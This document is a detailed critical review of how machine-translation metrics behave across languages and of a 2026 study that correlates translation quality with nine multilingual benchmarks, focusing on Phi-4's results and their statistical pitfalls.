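xCOMET = 1/9 × source score + 1/3 × reference score + 1/3 × score with both + 2/9 × error score

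The error score starts at 1 and loses 1/25 for each minor error, 5/25 for each major one and 10/25 for each critical one, down to a minimum of 0. If the model labelled "ten" in the clinic sentence as a major error and found nothing else wrong, the error score would be 0.8. If it labelled the error critical, the score would be 0.6. The labels also let a user see why a translation scored badly.

MetricX is a Google metric that predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where 0 is a perfect translation. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found that a version trained only on human ratings missed some bad translations. In a test with pairs of good and deliberately spoiled translations, it scored an empty translation as worse than a real one only 51% of the time. For translations with the end cut off, it got 69% of the pairs right. After artificial examples of such failures and more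 direct-assessment ratings were added to the last stage of training, these figures rose to 97% and 96%.

Issaka and colleagues report MetricX scores for which higher is better, although raw MetricX scores measure error. For example, Phi-4 gets 20.56 in Catalan and 3.25 in Amharic, which as raw scores would mean that it translates into Amharic far better than into Catalan. The reported scores are consistent with subtracting the raw score from 25, but the paper does not state a conversion. Such a conversion changes only the sign of a correlation with a benchmark, such as from −0.89 to 0.89. It matters more when comparing the scores with those in another study.

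*SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a metric of translation quality for languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Up to six systems translated 1,500 news sentences into each of 12 languages. Two native speakers per language then rated how well the translations preserved the meaning, without judging style or grammar separately. The metric builds on a model already trained on text in 76 languages widely spoken in Africa.

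### Comparing scores across languages

Finding out which languages a model handles well means comparing its scores across target languages, and the metrics themselves make that hard.

Word structure is one obstacle. In Azerbaijani, "in our houses" is a single word, *evlərimizdə*, and "from our houses" is *evlərimizdən*. A model that confuses the two gets no words right in Azerbaijani, but two out of three in English. BLEU therefore tends to be lower in languages that build long words from many parts. spBLEU and chrF++ reduce the problem, because most of the word still matches, but they don't remove it. The vocabulary behind spBLEU may split words of a low-resource language into smaller pieces, which match more easily by chance.

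Scoring software can create differences between languages that have nothing to do with translation quality. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, has a BLEU score of 32 in both Bulgarian and Czech, and it answers 83% of the Belebele questions correctly in Bulgarian and 85% in Czech. But it scores 0.19 in Bulgarian and 0.53 in Czech on ROUGE-L, another lexical metric. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The likely reason for the gap is that common ROUGE-L software discards letters outside the basic Latin alphabet, and Bulgarian uses Cyrillic.

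The main question with a neural metric is whether its underlying model learned the language at all. Issaka and colleagues report results for Phi-4. Random guessing on Belebele would score 0.25.

| Target language | In XLM-R's training text | BLEU | chrF++ | xCOMET | MetricX, converted | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | Yes | 32.04 | 52.84 | 0.85 | 19.55 | 0.85 |
| Azerbaijani | Yes | 6.88 | 30.98 | 0.33 | 9.46 | 0.59 |
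| Cebuano | No | 13.08 | 40.84 | 0.23 | 10.99 | 0.57 |
| Bambara | No | 2.27 | 17.57 | 0.23 | 5.85 | 0.32 |
| Amharic | Yes | 1.11 | 10.82 | 0.22 | 3.25 | 0.29 |
| Tibetan | No | 0.54 | 28.16 | 0.34 | 12.57 | 0.29 |

Phi-4's translations into Bambara and Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, both score 0.23 on xCOMET, near the bottom for all languages. But Phi-4's BLEU score is nearly six times as high in Cebuano as in Bambara, its chrF++ score is more than twice as high, and its reading comprehension is far better. The Cebuano translations are almost certainly better, but the xCOMET scores don't reflect the difference.

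The reason is probably the training text of xCOMET's underlying model, XLM-R. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced XLM-R, lists the languages in that text, and neither Cebuano nor Bambara is among them. *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling* (Goyal, Du and colleagues, 2021) reports that the larger versions used in xCOMET were trained on the same text. The list includes Filipino, which is related to Cebuano, but that was apparently not enough. MetricX, whose underlying model, mT5, was trained on text that included Cebuano, gives Cebuano a clearly better score than Bambara.

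The comparison with Azerbaijani supports the same conclusion. Phi-4's reading comprehension is about equal in Azerbaijani and Cebuano. BLEU and chrF++ are higher for Cebuano, partly because Azerbaijani has longer words. xCOMET is higher for Azerbaijani, which XLM-R was trained on.

A neural metric can also score translations too high in a language its underlying model was not trained on. Tibetan was not in the training text of XLM-R, which underlies xCOMET, or mT5, which underlies MetricX. Phi-4 barely beats guessing on Tibetan reading comprehension, and its BLEU score for Tibetan is close to zero. Yet xCOMET rates its Tibetan translations slightly above its Azerbaijani ones, and MetricX rates them above its Cebuano ones. A researcher who used either metric to screen languages might wrongly pass Tibetan.

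chrF++ scores are hard to compare across scripts. Phi-4 gets 28 in Tibetan and 11 in Amharic, although its reading score is the same in both. Part of the difference may be real, but chance matches probably explain much of it. Tibetan has about 30 basic letters and puts a dot between syllables, so even unrelated sentences share many short character sequences. Amharic has more than 200 characters, most of which stand for a consonant and a vowel together, so unrelated sentences share fewer. A chrF++ score of 20 could therefore indicate some ability in one language and almost none in another.

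The amount of training text for each listed language also matters. XLM-R's training text had 55.6 billion tokens of English, 2.5 billion of Czech and only 68 million of Amharic. Neural metrics are least dependable for languages with little text, which are mostly the ones that need a proxy.

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers usually check a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings, and the result depends heavily on whether they compare averages or single sentences. In *No Language Left Behind* (2022), spBLEU and chrF++ both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings averaged for each system and language pair. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites results for translation into English in which BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for system averages but below 0.5 for single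 sentences. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) also found much lower correlations for single sentences, including when the human scores came from professionals' error annotations.

For African languages, early neural metrics had two handicaps, as *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) explains: there were few human ratings to learn from, and the underlying models covered few of the languages. Li and colleagues tested how much their new ratings helped. They compared metrics with human ratings of single sentences in ten languages, including Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that they had left out of training. They also asked chatbots to rate the translations, with five rated examples in the prompt. These are some of the Spearman correlations:

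| Target language | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET-22 | MetricX-24 | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Hausa | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Kikuyu | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Wolof | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

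COMET-22, an older metric related to xCOMET, also uses XLM-R. It beats chrF++ only in Amharic and Hausa, the only two of the ten languages in XLM-R's training text. In the other eight, its correlation with human ratings is between 0.20 and 0.36. This fits the Cebuano result, although Li and colleagues did not test xCOMET.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the neural metrics. To remove careless ratings, the researchers dropped translations with very high human ratings but very low chrF scores, or the reverse. Because chrF is chrF++ without the word sequences, this makes chrF++ look better than it is. But they filtered every language this way, so the filtering does not explain why COMET-22 does so much worse in the eight languages that XLM-R was not trained on.

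SSA-COMET has the same weakness, even though it was made for African languages. Its underlying model had no Emakhuwa in its training text, and SSA-COMET does worse than chrF++ on that language, so it cannot be relied on for all African languages.

Some of the lower correlations reflect disagreement between raters. On 300 translations that both raters of a language scored, their Spearman correlation was 0.78 in Kikuyu but 0.48 in Hausa. SSA-COMET's correlations in those languages are 0.77 and 0.50, so its scores match a rater's about as closely as the raters' scores match each other. In Zulu, the raters' correlation was 0.11, and the researchers left the language out of the test. Measuring how well any metric works in Zulu would require better ratings.

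Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google chatbot from 2025, did as well as SSA-COMET on average and best of all in Emakhuwa. It also depended less on the reference. Without one, its average correlation fell by 0.02, compared with 0.05 for SSA-COMET and 0.11 for MetricX-24. That is useful when references are faulty, and newer chatbots may well do better. But a chatbot has to understand Bambara to rate Bambara translations, and the proxy was supposed to test whether chatbots understand such languages. Before relying on its ratings, researchers would have to compare them with those of Bambara speakers, as Li and colleagues did for their ten languages.

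Using two kinds of metric together is a safeguard that requires fewer resources. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a study of scientific translation into African languages, relies mainly on SSA-COMET but also reports chrF. If SSA-COMET is high and chrF is low, the model may have written fluent text that is not a proper translation, for example because it is in the wrong language. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes the successor to MetricX-24 that Google entered in the WMT evaluation task. As a result, scores from different versions of MetricX now appear side by side, and studies need to state which version they used.

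### Predicting success at a task

A metric might agree with human raters and still be a poor guide to whether a translation is good enough for some purpose. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022) studied this by translating test questions from other languages into English and giving them to models that had learned a task in English. The tasks were turning questions about flights into database queries, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and tracking what a customer wants in a conversation.

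The researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly in the original English. If it failed on the translated version, they attributed the error to the translation. In one Chinese example, a customer asks whether Cambridge has good Jamaican food. In the translation, the customer asks whether Cambridge has "a good meal in Jamaica", so the system would look for restaurants in Jamaica.

For each of nine metrics, Moghe and colleagues chose a threshold and checked whether translations above it led to correct answers and those below it to wrong ones. They measured the agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's r for two yes-or-no variables. The highest correlation for any metric was 0.23 on the flight task, 0.14 on the answer-finding task and 0.26 on the conversation task. The researchers call anything below 0.3 negligible. Neural metrics were not consistently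 better than chrF, which did best on the flight task.

The mistakes of one neural metric, COMET-DA, show why. It gave a high score to a translated flight request that had lost the words "United Airlines", and a low score to a correct translation of another request. The researchers examined samples of its mistakes in Chinese, Hindi and Russian. Between 49% and 73% of the working translations it rejected, depending on the task, contained no error, and these often just used different words from the reference. The failed translations it accepted usually contained a mistranslation, such as "Lester" for "Leicester", a small slip in the text that sends the customer to the wrong place.

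The study is older than xCOMET and MetricX-24, which might do better, and most of its languages have plenty of training text. It also does not show that translation is a poor proxy for whole languages. Errors on single sentences can cancel out, so a model's average translation score may still show that it handles Spanish better than Hindi. But a developer cannot use the score to predict which Hindi requests will go wrong.

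The best pass mark differed greatly between languages. In the flight task, it averaged 15.5 BLEU, with a standard deviation of 8.8. Those marks were for single sentences, but translation-first screening also needs a cut-off, and using the same one for all languages would probably be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Setting a separate cut-off for each language requires results from another test in that language, and most languages lack such results.

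## The 2026 study that correlated translation with nine benchmarks

Issaka and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of whether models that translate well into a language also do well at other tasks in it. They found strong correlations for most of their 14 models. But the figures they highlight come from one model, and some depend on benchmarks that this model mostly failed.

### Design

The 14 models have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Six are from Alibaba's Qwen family, four are from Google's Gemma 3 family, one is from Meta (Llama 3.3) and one is from Microsoft (Phi-4). The other two are a Qwen model and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further, so all 14 originate from only four companies. All date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

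Each model translated three sets of English texts (FLORES-200, WMT24++ and NTREX-128) with reasoning modes off. Turning reasoning off was sensible for translation. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models, including Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-R1, with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the translations worse in every language pair, except that it helped Claude with Farsi. Turning it off is harder to defend for mathematics, because writing out the steps usually helps a lot, and Issaka and colleagues had the models give only a final answer.

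The study used three neural metrics (xCOMET, MetricX and SSA-COMET) and four lexical ones (BLEU, chrF++, ROUGE-L and METEOR) to score the translations. METEOR counts matching words and also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word.

For each model, the researchers then correlated translation scores with benchmark scores across languages. For example, Phi-4 has an xCOMET score and a score on the benchmark HellaSwag in each of 30 languages, and these 30 pairs give one correlation. Seven metrics, three translation sets and nine benchmarks give 189 correlations per model.

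The study tested whether a correlation could be due to chance by randomly reassigning the scores among the languages 2,000 times and counting how often an equally strong correlation appeared. A result counted as significant if this happened less than 5% of the time. Correlations between WMT24++ and the two African benchmarks could never pass this test, because WMT24++ has only three languages in common with them (French, Swahili and Zulu). Three scores can be arranged in only six ways, so even a perfect correlation would turn up by chance at least one time in six. All the correlations of 1.00 in the results come from these three languages.

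### Results for Phi-4

The main results are for Phi-4, which Issaka and colleagues chose as a representative case because it "exhibits stable behavior across tasks and metrics". For each metric, they report the median over all benchmarks and translation sets:

| Metric | Median r |
|---|---|
| xCOMET | 0.91 |
| MetricX | 0.89 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.87 |
| BLEU | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.66 |
| chrF++ | 0.63 |
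| METEOR | 0.62 |

The paper states that the median is above 0.80 for most metrics, but only the three neural metrics have medians that high. Its conclusion repeats the neural medians without mentioning Phi-4, so a reader could easily mistake them for averages over all 14 models.

The medians do not depend much on the other two translation sets. With FLORES-200 alone, they are 0.90 for xCOMET and MetricX, 0.84 for SSA-COMET and 0.79 for BLEU.

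The benchmarks differ more. In the table below, the language counts and the BLEU and xCOMET columns are for FLORES-200. The last column is the median over all seven metrics and all three translation sets.

| Benchmark | Task | Languages | BLEU | xCOMET | Median r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMMLU | Exam questions in African languages | 17 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most sensible way to continue a text | 30 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
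| Belebele | Multiple-choice questions about a short passage | 115 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Global MMLU | Exam questions in academic subjects | 14 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| MLQA | Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 6 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 31 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| AfriXNLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 17 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
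| MGSM | School mathematics problems in words | 10 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| INCLUDE | Questions that draw on regional knowledge | 44 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Belebele provides the best evidence because it covers by far the most languages, including many low-resource ones. With SSA-COMET as the metric, the correlation is 0.936 (ρ is 0.943). A straight line fitted to these scores would predict Phi-4's reading scores, which range from 25% to 90% across languages, with a typical error of about seven percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell languages that Phi-4 reads well from those it barely reads, but not to rank languages with similar scores.

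Belebele takes its passages from FLORES-200, but this overlap is probably not the only reason the correlation is high. The correlation is 0.93 across 85 languages with translations of NTREX-128, which contains different texts, and 0.85 across 51 languages with WMT24++.

HellaSwag and TruthfulQA also have high correlations, but both are machine-translated, and Issaka and colleagues themselves criticise machine-translated benchmarks as unreliable. A bad translation of the questions can lower a model's score even in a language it understands.

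The low correlations for some lexical metrics are partly due to flaws in the metrics themselves. METEOR scores Phi-4's Japanese translations at 0.00 and its Chinese ones at 0.03, although xCOMET scores them at 0.89 and 0.86. METEOR probably treats a stretch of text without spaces as a single word. That would help explain why METEOR's correlation with Global MMLU, which includes both languages, is only 0.41, compared with 0.96 for xCOMET.

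Issaka and colleagues compared chrF++ scores across target languages, although the scores are hard to compare across scripts. This probably also affected their chrF++ correlations, which may understate how closely translation quality follows the benchmarks. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing chrF++ scores only between translations into the same language.

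### Benchmarks that Phi-4 mostly failed

Phi-4's scores on four of the nine benchmarks are so low that the correlations mean little.

MLQA is the clearest case. Its scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phi-4 scored between 0.00 and 0.03 in all six languages, including German and Spanish, which it otherwise handles well. Most likely its answers were in the wrong format, for example full sentences where the test expects a few words. The correlation of 0.95 between MetricX and MLQA is therefore based on tiny differences between six near-zero scores.

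On MGSM, Phi-4 solved between 29% and 39% of the problems in German, French, Spanish and Japanese, but no more than 6% in each of the other six languages. It solved 2% in Russian and 6% in Chinese, although it answered 88% of the Belebele questions correctly in Russian and 90% in Chinese. If Phi-4 can read a passage in Russian, it can probably read a school mathematics problem too. The scoring software accepted only exact matches, so it may have rejected right answers that came with extra text.

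MGSM is also the benchmark that has an unusually high correlation with ROUGE-L, 0.78. ROUGE-L software often ignores letters outside the Latin alphabet. Phi-4's translations score 0.70 in French and 0.60 in German, but 0.19 in both Russian and Chinese. The ROUGE-L and MGSM scores agree partly because both are very low in Russian and Chinese, and neither seems to be low because Phi-4 is bad at those languages.

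AfriMMLU has the highest median of all, but it depends on two languages. The questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Phi-4 scored 65% in French, 44% in Swahili and between 29% and 39% in the other 15 languages. For BLEU and FLORES-200, the correlation changes as follows:

| Languages included | r |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.95 |
| Without French | 0.71 |
| Without French and Swahili | 0.17 |

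So translation scores show, as expected, that Phi-4 is much better in French than in Wolof or Xhosa. But they are almost no help in identifying which of the 15 weak languages it handles best, perhaps because it handles none of them well enough for the benchmark to show a difference.

The same weakness is more severe in AfriXNLI. Guessing among its three possible answers would score 33%, and Phi-4 scored only 45% even in French.

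In the published table of Phi-4's scores, the translation scores from Danish onward are placed one row too low, apparently because the row for Welsh is missing. Moving them up one row reproduces the reported correlations, such as 0.68 between BLEU and MGSM, so the error did not affect the analysis.

Without the four benchmarks, the study still has Belebele, Global MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and INCLUDE. Their correlations with xCOMET on FLORES-200 are between 0.77 and 0.97, with a median of 0.93, so the main finding for Phi-4 does not depend on the failed tests. But for low-resource languages, nearly all of the remaining evidence comes from Belebele. Global MMLU includes Swahili and Yoruba, while most of the languages in HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and INCLUDE have a lot of training text.

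INCLUDE has the lowest correlation of the five. One reason may be that its questions are harder in some languages than in others, a difference that translation scores cannot predict. Phi-4 scored 80% in Macedonian and 45% in Finnish on INCLUDE, but on Belebele it did slightly better in Finnish than in Macedonian.

### The other 13 models

Issaka and colleagues also averaged the correlations of all 14 models and conclude that the link holds from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The results for single models are less consistent:

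- **Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters)** resembles Phi-4 on the African benchmarks. The correlation between MetricX and AfriXNLI, for example, is 0.85. Most of its correlations with MGSM and INCLUDE are not significant.
- **The Qwen models** often have correlations above 0.9 with the African benchmarks, but none of their correlations with MGSM is significant. The link is somewhat weaker in the smallest models.
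- **The two DeepSeek models** have high correlations with AfriMMLU, AfriXNLI and HellaSwag, and low ones with MGSM.
- **Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters** behaves much like the Qwen models.
- **Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters** shows what the researchers call a "near complete breakdown" of the pattern.
- **Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters** has results that they describe as chaotic and similar to those of the smallest Gemma. Its correlation between SSA-COMET and MGSM is -0.74, so it did worse at mathematics in the languages it translated into better.

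Phi-4 is therefore not very representative. According to the paper's appendix, it has strong correlations even on benchmarks that were difficult for other models, and MGSM is the biggest exception. The median of 0.72 for MGSM probably overstates how well translation predicted performance in mathematics for most of the models.

The Qwen models' correlations on MGSM may still be moderate even though they are not significant. MGSM has only ten languages, so a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant.

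The -0.74 might also be due to chance. The study has 882 correlations for FLORES-200 alone (63 for each model), so about 44 would be significant by chance even if translation were unrelated to every benchmark, and about half of those would be negative. But chance is less likely to explain chaotic results across many benchmarks.

The correlations may have broken down in the smallest Gemma because it was close to guessing in most languages. That explanation seems unlikely for the largest one, which should be at least as capable as the 12-billion-parameter version. Issaka and colleagues do not explain the result. The cause could be a technical fault, such as answers in a format that the software could not read, but confirming this would require the raw outputs. Until the cause is known, users cannot assume that the correlations found for one model hold for another, even one from the same family.

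### Conclusions and stated limits

Issaka and colleagues conclude that translation quality is a cheap first sign of how well a model handles a language, and suggest that the two draw on the same internal representations. They recommend translation for screening, not as a replacement for other benchmarks, and name these limits:

- The translation sets contain mostly standard written language, with little dialect, informal speech or mixing of languages.
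- Neural metrics may be biased against languages that are rare in their training data.
- Some benchmarks share very few languages with the translation sets, which makes the correlations unstable and can exaggerate them.
- The study used one prompt and tested only translation from English.
- The models may have seen the test material in training.
- A correlation does not show that translation and the other tasks depend on the same abilities.

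These limits are reasonable, but they leave out the failed benchmarks and the differences between Phi-4 and the other models. The paper also overstates coverage when it suggests that translation metrics could assess thousands of languages, since FLORES-200 covers about 200 and the study used 120.

### Later tests

No one appears to have repeated the whole study, and the project page lists only the original 2026 preprint. The closest thing to an independent test is *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 reasoning models on mathematics problems and compared the results with chrF++ scores on FLORES+. The 500 problems range from school exercises to olympiad questions. Native speakers checked and corrected machine translations of them in 18 languages, ranging from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 speakers in Germany.

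The correlation was 0.45, lower than the 0.63 between chrF++ and MGSM for Phi-4. Hämmerl and colleagues described the link between translation and mathematics as weak and found that success depended more on how well a model followed instructions.

The test's scoring and token limit may have weakened the link. The overall score gives more than half of the weight to the hardest of four levels, where a model may fail even if it understands the question. The models also had to finish within about 2,000 tokens, which is short for an olympiad problem. The result still supports Issaka and colleagues' finding that, for most of their models, translation is a poor guide to mathematical ability.

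Al Ali and colleagues provide indirect support for a link between translation and reading. They tried 27 measures of how similarly a model represents a FLORES-200 sentence and its English version internally, for 44 languages and six versions of three models. The best measure for each version had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.97 with Belebele scores and 0.63 to 0.88 with the quality of translation from each language. The same kind of measure therefore predicts both abilities, as one would expect if a model translates well from the languages it reads well. Reporting the best of 27 measures somewhat inflates these figures. The researchers also warn that Belebele and FLORES-200 cover the same kind of text, which may raise the correlations.

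### Earlier studies

*Is Translation All You Need?* (2024) reported a similar link. Models translated MGSM problems into English and then solved the translations, and higher BLEU scores generally went with more correct answers. However, a bad translation could directly cause a wrong answer. The strong correlation that Kang and colleagues found, described earlier, does not have this problem because their models solved the original problems. Both studies used translation into English. Issaka and colleagues used translation out of English, which may be one reason they found a weaker link with mathematics.

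*MEXA* (2024) also used FLORES sentences to predict benchmark scores, but, like Al Ali and colleagues, it compared a model's internal representations instead of its translations.

All of these studies mainly examine which languages a model handles well. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) instead examined which models are better in one language, comparing 35 Japanese and multilingual models on tests in Japanese and English. Models that did well in English usually did well on the Japanese version of the same test, with correlations of 0.91 for academic subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for writing code. But scores for translating from English into Japanese had almost no correlation with most English tests and only fairly weak correlations with the rest.

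An English mathematics test would thus have been a better guide to a model's mathematical ability in Japanese than a translation test. The result may partly reflect the choice of models, because developers had given some of them extra training in Japanese, which could improve translation without improving arithmetic. It also covers only one well-resourced language. Still, it is direct evidence against the claim that translation scores show which model is better. The correlations that Issaka and colleagues report do not contradict it, because each compares languages within a single model.

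## What produces the high correlations

Translation and reading scores may correlate highly because both depend on another factor, such as how much text in each language a model was trained on, so a high correlation does not show that both tasks use the same ability. The choice of languages and faults in the tests can also raise or lower the correlation.

### Resource level

Models tend to do better on all kinds of tasks in languages with more text. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in 63 languages on 15 benchmarks, none of which tested translation. The average score rose with every step in resource class, from 42% in class 1 to 70% in class 5.

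Translation follows the same pattern. *LingBench++* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.598 between a language's resource class and the quality of FLORES-200 translations from English into it. The correlation was weaker for translation into English. Issaka and colleagues tested only translation out of English, the direction that depends more on resources.

Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, correlated several measures of a language's resources with translation quality and reading comprehension. The amount of parallel text had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with translation quality across 807 languages, and 0.69 with reading comprehension across 112. The number of benchmarks that include a language had similar correlations, at 0.48 and 0.67. Models do not normally learn to read from benchmarks, so the number of benchmarks probably reflects how much attention a language gets in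 general. More attention could raise translation and reading scores separately, even if the two abilities had nothing in common.

*What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* (2024) examined the role of training text more directly. It tested six models on SIB-200, which involves classifying texts by topic in many languages, and found that the amount of pretraining text in each language was consistently a crucial factor in performance.

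A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would still agree if every language had the same amount of text. With x for translation, y for reading and z for the amount of text, the formula is:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

For Phi-4, the Spearman correlation between SSA-COMET and Belebele scores is 0.943 across 115 languages. If the amount of text correlated at 0.7 with both scores, about the highest that Massoud and Ahmadi found for either ability, the partial correlation controlling for the amount of text would still be 0.89. If the amount of text correlated at 0.9 with both scores, the partial correlation would be 0.70. It would reach zero only if the amount of text correlated at about 0.97 with both.

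The published measures of resources are therefore too weakly related to the scores to explain the link between them. But these measures count publicly available resources, while a model's ability depends on the text it was trained on, which developers rarely disclose. The amount of training text in each language probably correlates more strongly with both scores than the public counts do, but outsiders cannot calculate that correlation for Phi-4.

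Resource classes are an even rougher measure, accounting for only 61% of the variation in the index that Massoud and Ahmadi built from their counts. Albanian and Igbo are both in class 1, but Phi-4 answers 73% of the Belebele questions correctly in Albanian and 31% in Igbo. Icelandic and Wolof are both in class 2, but Phi-4 scores 72% in Icelandic and 26% in Wolof. Translation scores separate both pairs, so they contain information about Phi-4 that the classes do not. xCOMET is 0.60 for Albanian and 0.21 for Igbo, and 0.48 for Icelandic and 0.22 for Wolof.

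Other models' results also suggest that a translation score reflects more than how well resourced a language is. If it reflected only that, another model's scores would predict Phi-4's reading scores almost as well as Phi-4's own translation scores do. Uppadhyay and colleagues measured how similarly their seven models ranked the languages on each benchmark, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For Belebele, W was 0.696, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation between pairs of models of (7 × 0.696 − 1) / 6, or 0.65. Phi-4's translation scores predict its reading scores much better than that. The comparison is rough, because the seven models covered only 62 languages and two of the models come from a developer that specialises in Indian languages.

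The same researchers also looked for other causes with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The strongest predictor was how similarly a model represents FLORES-200 sentences in a given language and in English. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on knowledge tests and 9.4 points higher on a group of tests that includes Belebele. Resource class had a clear effect only on the second group, where it was 3.7 points.

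Al Ali and colleagues found that similar measures predict both reading and translation, so the way a model represents a language may be a common cause of both. But more training text probably also makes the representations more similar, and resource class is too rough a measure of the amount of text to remove its effect. The regression therefore does not rule out training text as the underlying cause.

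### An example with 18 languages

The strength of the correlation also depends on which languages a study includes. The table shows Phi-4's scores in nine languages it handles well and nine it handles badly, hand-picked to make the effect easy to see.

| Handled well | xCOMET | Belebele | Handled badly | xCOMET | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.97 | 0.83 | Hausa | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Portuguese | 0.95 | 0.86 | Xhosa | 0.23 | 0.35 |
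| Italian | 0.94 | 0.83 | Zulu | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| French | 0.93 | 0.85 | Amharic | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Russian | 0.92 | 0.88 | Wolof | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Japanese | 0.89 | 0.79 | Yoruba | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.86 | 0.90 | Jinghpaw | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Polish | 0.86 | 0.83 | Tigrinya | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Korean | 0.82 | 0.86 | Somali | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For all 18 languages together, r is 0.99, but among the nine on the left it is −0.19. In that group, German has the best translation score but only an average reading score, while Chinese has the best reading score and one of the lower translation scores. Among the nine on the right, r is 0.62, although their xCOMET scores differ by no more than 0.04.

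The numerator of Pearson's formula explains the jump. It is the sum, over all languages, of the product of each language's distances from the two averages. For all 18 languages, this sum is 1.622. The gap between the two groups accounts for all of it, because the differences within the groups contribute −0.002 on the left and 0.002 on the right, which cancel. The correlation can therefore be 0.99 even if translation scores are useless for ranking the nine languages Phi-4 handles well.

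The example exaggerates because it leaves out languages in the middle, such as Swahili (0.52 and 0.68) and Armenian (0.36 and 0.61). With all 115 languages, r is 0.93.

The −0.19 does not show that the link disappears in well-resourced languages either. A correlation gets weaker when all the scores are similar, which statisticians call range restriction. The reason is that chance differences stay the same size while the real differences shrink. If the same straight line and the same amount of scatter apply everywhere, the correlation in a narrower group should be:

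r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation for all languages, and u is the standard deviation of the translation scores in the narrower group divided by their standard deviation for all languages. The xCOMET scores have a standard deviation of about 0.27 across the 115 languages and 0.05 among the nine well-handled ones, so u is about 0.18 and r′ is about 0.4. With only nine languages, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily give a measured correlation anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with a link that is equally strong at every level.

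Range restriction affects other studies too. On SIB-200, Al Ali and colleagues found a best correlation between scores and similarity to English of 0.97 for one version of Ministral but only about 0.7 for Gemma. Ministral scored around 20 out of 100 in Amharic, and a single such outlier can raise a correlation considerably. Massoud and Ahmadi called their results for labelling parts of speech inconclusive because scores were close to the maximum in nearly all the languages tested.

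As models improve, more languages will reach high scores on both translation and reading. The correlation within a model may then fall even if translation is as closely tied to reading as before.

### Correlations within resource tiers

Comparing only languages with similar resources limits the effect of resource level. Issaka and colleagues did this for Phi-4, grouping languages into three resource tiers. The figures below are medians for each benchmark, and a dash means they give no figure.

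| Benchmark | High | Medium | Low | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| HellaSwag | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| INCLUDE | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.915 | 0.62 |
| Global MMLU | 0.70 | 0.98 | – | 0.78 |
| AfriMMLU | – | 0.815 | −0.075 | 0.92 |
| AfriXNLI | – | 0.44 | −0.15 | 0.72 |
| MGSM | 0.50 | −0.30 | – | 0.72 |
| MLQA | 0.76 | – | – | 0.76 |

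Belebele has enough languages for a useful comparison within resource tiers. The correlation falls to 0.35 in the high tier but stays at 0.88 and 0.86 in the other two. If resource level alone produced the correlation, it should fall sharply in all three. The languages that need a proxy are mostly in the lower tiers, where the correlation stays high.

Range restriction probably explains much of the difference. Phi-4's reading scores are between 79% and 90% in nearly all of the best-resourced languages. In the low tier, they range from 25% in Shan, a language of Myanmar, to more than 70% in languages such as Albanian.

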